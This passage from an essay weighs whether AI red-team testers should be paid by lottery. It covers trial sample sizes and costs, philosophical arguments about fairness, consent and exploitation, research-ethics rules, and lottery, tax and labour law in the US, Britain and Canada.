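Suppose 30% of testers on fixed payments are still active after six months, and the organiser wants to know whether a lottery raises this to 40%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is

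n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 356

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.35 from averaging the two retention rates. Three groups would need 1,068 people. If the organiser treats all three comparisons between groups as equally important and corrects for the added risk of a false alarm, each group would need about 475 people. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,377 people per group even without that correction.

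The invented programme is far too small for the trial. Splitting its 200 testers three ways would leave about 67 in each group, and the trial would fail to detect a rise from 30% to 40% about three times in four. Gray Swan's three-week contest to hijack AI agents had only 464 participants, so several companies might have to run the trial together.

If all 1,068 testers filed two valid reports a month for six months, the rewards would cost about $128,000 and checking the reports would cost nearly $1.3 million. The actual total would be lower because many testers would leave, but checking would still be the main expense. The organiser could reduce that expense by choosing targets where software can confirm most failures, such as a model that must not reveal a password.

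The organiser should also publish the exact payment rules and the reasons for them. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that researchers usually set pay by rule of thumb, without explaining the amount.

Since everyone would join before learning how they would be paid, this trial couldn't show whether a lottery attracts more people. To test that, the organiser could send out invitations that advertise either fixed payments or a lottery, chosen at random. The organiser would have to exclude those recruits from the retention comparison, because the two offers might attract different kinds of people.

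## Is it fair, and is it legal?

Even if a trial showed that testers find more failures for the same money under a lottery, they could still object to it. Two people who file the same reports have the same chance of winning, but one may get $1,000 and the other nothing. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether one compares the testers before or after the draw.

### Equal chances and equal pay

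In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a theory which implies that if giving a prize to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better, because it gives Ben a fair chance.

In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller describes the philosopher John Broome's explanation of why Diamond might be right. For Broome, fairness concerns claims. A claim is a reason, owed to a particular person, for giving that person a good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal amounts. If only one of them can have the good, a draw gives them equal chances, but one of them still gets everything. The draw is therefore fairer than just picking someone, but less fair than giving the good to nobody. People hold it anyway because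 wasting the good would be worse.

This defence works for a kidney, which two patients can't share, but an organiser can divide $1,000. Piller writes that people who put equal effort into producing something divisible should get equal shares, and anyone who contributed more should get more. A fixed payment for each valid report follows this rule.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager have argued that a lottery is a kind of division, in which a hundred people with equal tickets each hold a hundredth of the prize in the form of a chance. Piller replies that this divides the good "in name only", because one person still gets all of it. Kornhauser and Sager were also writing about goods that people can't otherwise divide, so their argument gives little support for awarding cash by lottery, which they can divide.

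A draw may still be a reasonable second best when the shares would be too small to be worth claiming, such as 25 cents. But letting small payments build up often solves that problem, and it hardly arises at $10 per report.

A defender of the lottery could answer that testers have no claim to a share of the money. Broome left open where claims come from. If they come from the work, the losers get less than they deserve. If they come from the organiser's promise, testers who knew the rules had a claim only to a ticket and an honest draw, which the losers received. That answer seems good enough for someone who turned down a sure payment, but it is less convincing when the lottery was the only offer or when testers misunderstood their chances.

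Fairness also depends on how tickets are given out. One ticket per person ignores how much each tester contributed, while one ticket per valid report resembles the weighted lottery that Broome suggests for unequal claims. Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that someone with a much weaker claim should have no chance at all. Piller partly shares this concern. If two people finish a job early and only one can go home, a weighted draw seems fair to Piller when they did nearly equal work, but not when one did far more.

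The worked comparison included a case like this, in which 20 testers filed 11 reports a month each and 180 filed 1 each. The occasional testers held 180 of the 400 tickets, so 45% of the prizes would go to people who filed a single report. More draws with smaller prizes would bring each tester's share of the winnings closer to their share of the work, but would also make the lottery more like a fixed payment.

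### Consent to a bad bet

A lottery that motivates people because they overestimate small chances relies on a mistake. *Offering Lottery Entry as an Incentive for Research Participation Compromises Informed Consent* (2023) raises two objections to recruiting study participants with lottery entries. Participants usually don't know their odds, so they can't weigh the possible benefit against the risks. Even when they do know, the lottery exploits their difficulty with small probabilities. The paper concludes that lotteries are no more ethical than paying people, where paying them is feasible.

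Whether testers are underpaid depends on how the organiser uses this mistake. If the organiser replaces a sure 25 cents with a 1-in-100 chance of $25, the average payment stays the same, so testers as a group lose nothing. But the organiser could cut the prize to about $6.70. According to the standard weighting formula, testers would still find the lottery as attractive as a sure 25 cents. They would then receive less than 7 cents per report on average, and would have agreed to that only because they misjudged the lottery.

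Even a lottery with the full prize can lead people to work more hours than they would if they saw the odds clearly. But people can also understand the odds and still prefer the lottery. A single $1,000 payment might buy a new computer, while a few dollars a month might go unnoticed. Many of the academics who chose the lottery over a sure gift card may just have wanted to avoid hassle.

Offering a choice of payment would give such people a lottery without imposing it on everyone else. Alston and colleagues suggest also letting people decline payment, which leaves more of a fixed budget for the others. If 18% of the testers in the worked comparison declined, as in that survey, the organiser could raise the payment for the rest from $10 to about $12.20 per report. But each person who chooses the fixed payment brings back some of the paperwork that the lottery was supposed to remove.

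Stating the odds is cheaper than guaranteeing a minimum, but an organiser with a fixed prize doesn't know the odds in advance. The organiser could publish the number of tickets in past draws and keep a running count for the current one. Stating the chance of winning nothing all year, about 79% with the large draws, would also help, because a 0.5% chance in each draw is hard to picture. Some people would still overrate their chances, so a guaranteed minimum would protect them better than information alone.

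### Who can afford to lose

People who need the money can't easily wait a year for a prize. Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, guidance on behalf of Mechanical Turk workers, cites studies suggesting that the most active 10% or so complete perhaps 80% of the tasks, and many of these workers need the money to make ends meet. If AI testers are similar, a lottery could drive away some of the people who do the most work. Those who stayed would tend to have another income, and they may be less likely to notice failures that mainly affect poorer users.

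Research ethicists also worry about "unjust inducement", in which payments attract too many poor people, who carry more than their share of the burdens of research. In Relias Media's *Paying Participants?*, Fernandez Lynch accepts that the concern is legitimate but says the right response could be to pay more rather than less.

*Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* tested whether this happens. Researchers randomly offered patients $0, $200 or $500 to join a smoking-cessation trial, and $0, $100 or $300 to join a trial about walking. The paper reports no evidence of unjust inducement, or of undue inducement, in which money leads people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. In the walking trial, the payments did not raise the share who agreed to take part, which was 45% at $0, 48% at $100 and 43% at $300. These payments were guaranteed, so the trials can't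 show whether the chance of a large prize would cloud people's judgement.

Some testers also have to read disturbing material, such as encouragement to self-harm or abuse aimed at their own community. This is hard on all of them, whether or not they find a failure or win the draw, so prizes for a few are a poor way to compensate them. The Korean study of stereotypes paid all its participants $38. An organiser could likewise pay everyone who tests distressing topics and run the lottery only for other work.

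Testers should also be able to stop without losing their place in the draw. *Compensating Research Participants*, guidance from the American university William & Mary, includes sample wording that requires people to complete the entire survey to qualify for a drawing. That rule is reasonable for a harmless questionnaire, but with disturbing material it would give people a reason to continue when they should stop.

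### What research-ethics committees allow

Universities have rules for studies that pay people by lottery. These rules don't generally bind a company running its own testing programme, but they would affect a university running the trial proposed earlier.

HREA, a Canadian research-ethics authority, says in *Research Ethics Bulletin 3* (2018) that a draw may be acceptable if the prize is too small to influence participation unduly, whatever the odds. Researchers must tell participants the value of the prize, the chance of winning and the number of people in the study. The University of Guelph, also in Canada, requires any advertisement to state the prize and the odds. The Australian National University is stricter. Under its *Remuneration For Participants*, the university's committee doesn't normally allow lotteries, but makes exceptions for studies that would otherwise struggle to recruit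 enough people.

HREA's rule fits the red-teaming proposal badly. A university can plausibly call a $10 gift card a small thank-you, but a lottery for testers only works if it influences what they do, and a committee could easily find that a $1,000 prize influences them too much.

ANU also rules out lotteries in research on gambling or addiction. The main evidence on whether prize draws encourage gambling is fairly reassuring. *Prize-based contingency management does not increase gambling* (Petry, Kolodner and colleagues, 2006) compared 407 stimulant users who could win prizes during 12 weeks of treatment with 396 who received usual care. Over the study period, 26% of patients at ordinary outpatient clinics and 37% of those at methadone clinics gambled. The prize draws made no difference to gambling during treatment or in the three months afterwards.

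Only about 250 of these patients gambled at all, and Petry and colleagues did not recruit them for having a gambling problem. Clinic draws tend to offer frequent small prizes, which may tempt people less than a rare prize of $1,000. The result therefore doesn't show that a testing lottery would be safe for a compulsive gambler. An organiser could let people take a fixed payment instead of entering the draw, without asking them why.

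UConn Health's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that clinic draws aren't gambling because patients risk nothing. Testers do risk their time, and whether that counts as a stake is also the main legal question in the United States.

### When work becomes the price of a ticket

American law generally treats a scheme as a lottery if it combines a prize, chance and consideration (something participants give in return for their chance). Private lotteries are illegal in most states, apart from exceptions such as charity raffles. A contest avoids the problem by removing chance, and a shop's prize draw usually avoids it by letting people enter without buying anything. A red-teaming lottery has a prize and chance, so its legality depends on whether searching for failures counts as consideration.

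The US Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.* (1954) concerned radio and television shows that telephoned people at home and gave them prizes for answers such as the name of a tune. The regulator argued that the audience provided consideration by listening, because a larger audience was valuable to broadcasters. The court disagreed because contestants didn't have to buy anything or even leave home, and it refused to stretch a criminal statute to cover the shows. But a volunteer who does ten hours of skilled work contributes much more effort than someone who listens to the radio.

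*Economic Value, Equal Dignity and the Future of Sweepstakes*, by Cabot, Light and Rutledge, describes at least three tests that state courts have used. The last column of the table gives a likely answer for testers who earn tickets by filing reports.

| Test | What counts as consideration | Would testing count? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contract | Almost any inconvenience to the entrant or benefit to the organiser | Almost certainly |
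| Promoter benefit | A direct economic benefit to the organiser from any entrant | Arguably, since the reports are useful |
| Economic value | Something of economic value that the entrant gives up | Unclear |

Cabot and colleagues found in about 2009 that courts had largely moved to the economic value test, which helps the organiser. A Utah court that used the test refused to count time, effort and inconvenience as consideration. In another case, shoppers had to validate a coupon every week and be in a grocery store's car park for the draw. The court still found no consideration, because it required a payment that "can impoverish the individual who parts with it".

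But these cases involved errands, and a tester who spends 240 hours a year on reports could have earned money in that time. Kilpatrick Townsend, a law firm, warns that substantial effort, such as completing a lengthy survey or referring a friend, may count as consideration. A lottery that rewards testers for recruiting others would also raise this concern.

The closest match to a red-teaming lottery is a draw that a property company proposed in New York for estate agents who sold certain homes. Each seller would pay $300 into a fund, and after 50 sales one agent would win $10,000. Dennis Vacco, then the state's attorney general, concluded in *Formal Opinion No. 96-F1* (1996) that this would be an illegal lottery. The agents wouldn't pay to enter, but their services had a market value, and the draw was meant to make them work harder. Vacco found no court case on whether services could count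 as consideration, the legal term for what entrants give in exchange for a chance to win.

AI testers' work also has a market value, as bounties show, and the lottery would likewise be meant to make them work harder. Adding a guaranteed payment might not help, because the estate agents would also have earned their usual commission. The skill needed to find failures would not help much either, because the New York statute, *Gambling offenses; definitions of terms*, covers any contest whose outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even if skill also plays a part.

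An attorney general's opinion is advice rather than a court ruling, and courts in other states needn't follow it. Bug-bounty companies have run prize draws before, but that doesn't prove the draws were lawful.

Universities disagree about prize draws for research participants, who do much lighter work than red-teamers. William & Mary, in Virginia, tells its researchers that taking part in a study isn't consideration, so they needn't state exact odds. It also advises them to avoid words such as "raffle" and "win". In California, CSULB warns in its *Guidance for use of a Raffle/Lottery/Drawing to Compensate Research Participants* (2025) that state law prohibits draws that require consideration. Chapman University (2025), also in California, requires researchers to let people enter even if they decline to join the study. William & Mary's argument would be hard to apply to a red-teaming lottery,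 because it treats the prize as an incidental token of appreciation, whereas the lottery offers the prize as the main reward.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's *Gambling Act 2005* defines a lottery more narrowly. In a simple lottery, people have to pay to take part and the organiser allocates prizes wholly by chance. A complex lottery has several stages, and the first relies wholly on chance. Adding a skill requirement, such as a question, takes a scheme outside the definition only if it is hard enough to stop a significant proportion of people from entering or winning a prize.

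A draw limited to people with valid reports could well meet that standard. In Bugcrowd's old count, only about one submission in five was valid, so most attempts would earn no ticket. Britain's Gambling Commission likewise accepts a prize competition, in its guidance *Lotteries and the Gambling Act 2005*, if a significant proportion of people lack the skill or knowledge to enter.

Awarding tickets for documented attempts, successful or not, would be less legally secure because almost anyone could earn one. The scheme's legality would probably depend on whether testers pay to enter. Payment under Schedule 2 of the *Gambling Act 2005* includes money, "money's worth", and buying goods or services at a price that reflects the chance to take part. The schedule doesn't mention unpaid work. A court might decide that a valuable report is money's worth, or that the phrase doesn't cover labour. The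 government could settle the question by regulation, because the Act lets it specify which activities count as payment.

In Britain, the normal cost of a letter, phone call or other message doesn't count as payment to enter a lottery, but a fee to collect a prize does. So an organiser shouldn't make winners pay for their own identity checks.

Testers may also need a subscription to use the AI model. In Britain, a subscription at the ordinary price probably wouldn't count as payment to enter the lottery. It might in New York, where courts have treated buying cinema tickets or cigars at the regular price as payment for the chance at a prize that came with them. The organiser can avoid this risk by giving testers free access.

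Canadian universities interpret the Criminal Code in a way that would undermine the incentive. Queen's University (2024) tells researchers that, to comply, they should open draws to people who don't take part in the research and give all entrants an equal chance. Both instructions conflict with a lottery that gives one ticket per valid report. The University of Alberta's *The Use of Incentives In Research* adds that winning must depend partly on skill, which is why many Canadian draws include a skill-testing question. Finding a failure in an AI model surely tests skill better than an arithmetic question does, but that work could also count as consideration.

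### Free entry and testers abroad

The usual solution in the United States and Britain is to offer a free way to enter. In Britain, people must be able to enter by ordinary post or by another method that is neither more expensive nor less convenient than the paid one. The organiser must publicise the free route and treat both kinds of entrant alike in the draw. Cabot and colleagues describe similar requirements in American cases. In Massachusetts, for example, a court considered a coin-operated machine that also let people request a free play by post. A later court pointed out that this put non-paying players at a significant disadvantage.

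Free entry costs a shop little, because most customers still want the hamburger, but it could ruin a testing programme's lottery. Anyone who wanted only the prize would have no reason to spend ten hours on a report when a postcard earned the same ticket. If 1,600 postcards joined the 400 monthly reports in the worked comparison, the value of a ticket would fall from $10 to $2. A prolific tester might have eleven tickets, and people who entered by post would presumably need a way to get eleven too.

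If an organiser allowed free entry, the lottery would reward people for entering and would no longer give them a reason to find failures. The organiser would have to hope that testers search out of interest.

Including testers from other countries adds legal complications. Under New York law, it is no defence to a lottery offence that the draw takes place elsewhere and is lawful there (FindLaw, *Lottery offenses; no defense*). A British company whose draw complies with British law could therefore still have a legal problem if New Yorkers take part. Queen's University advises researchers to get American legal advice before opening a draw to US residents, and to provide the rules in French if people from Quebec can enter. ANU notes that the need for a permit varies between Australian states.

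Excluding places where a lottery is hard to run legally would reduce the risk, but lotteries seemed best suited to work that needs many people who speak different languages. Testing a model in forty languages could mean checking the lottery laws of dozens of countries. A fixed payment or a bounty avoids those laws, though the organiser still has to deal with tax.

### Tax and the minimum wage

A prize may be taxable, and a winner may not realise it. The University of Waterloo, in Canada, offers sample wording for telling research participants that the amount they receive is taxable and that they must report it. According to Turkopticon, honest American workers generally pay tax on their Mechanical Turk earnings as self-employed people. Tax authorities might treat a testing prize as earnings, because the winner worked for the ticket, or as an ordinary prize, and this could differ between countries.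 Alston and colleagues suggest that some people may refuse a small payment because they would have to report it to tax authorities or an employer. A lottery would spare most testers that trouble because they would win nothing.

Turkopticon also states that crowdworkers are legally contractors and so have no right to a minimum wage. That describes the usual arrangement on one American platform and isn't a rule for everyone who works online. Courts in the United States and Britain look beyond the contract's label to how people actually work, including how much control the organiser has over them.

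A tester who chooses when to search and what to target looks like an independent contractor or a hobbyist. The case for employment rights becomes stronger if the organiser assigns targets, sets hours and supervises the work. An organiser trying to keep the same testers for a year might be tempted to do all three.

If testers did have a right to a minimum wage, a lottery couldn't provide it, because the losers would have worked for nothing. At a minimum wage of $10 an hour, a tester who files two reports a month, each requiring ten hours, would be owed $200 a month, ten times the average value of the tester's tickets. The organiser could still hold a draw, but only as a bonus on top of wages.
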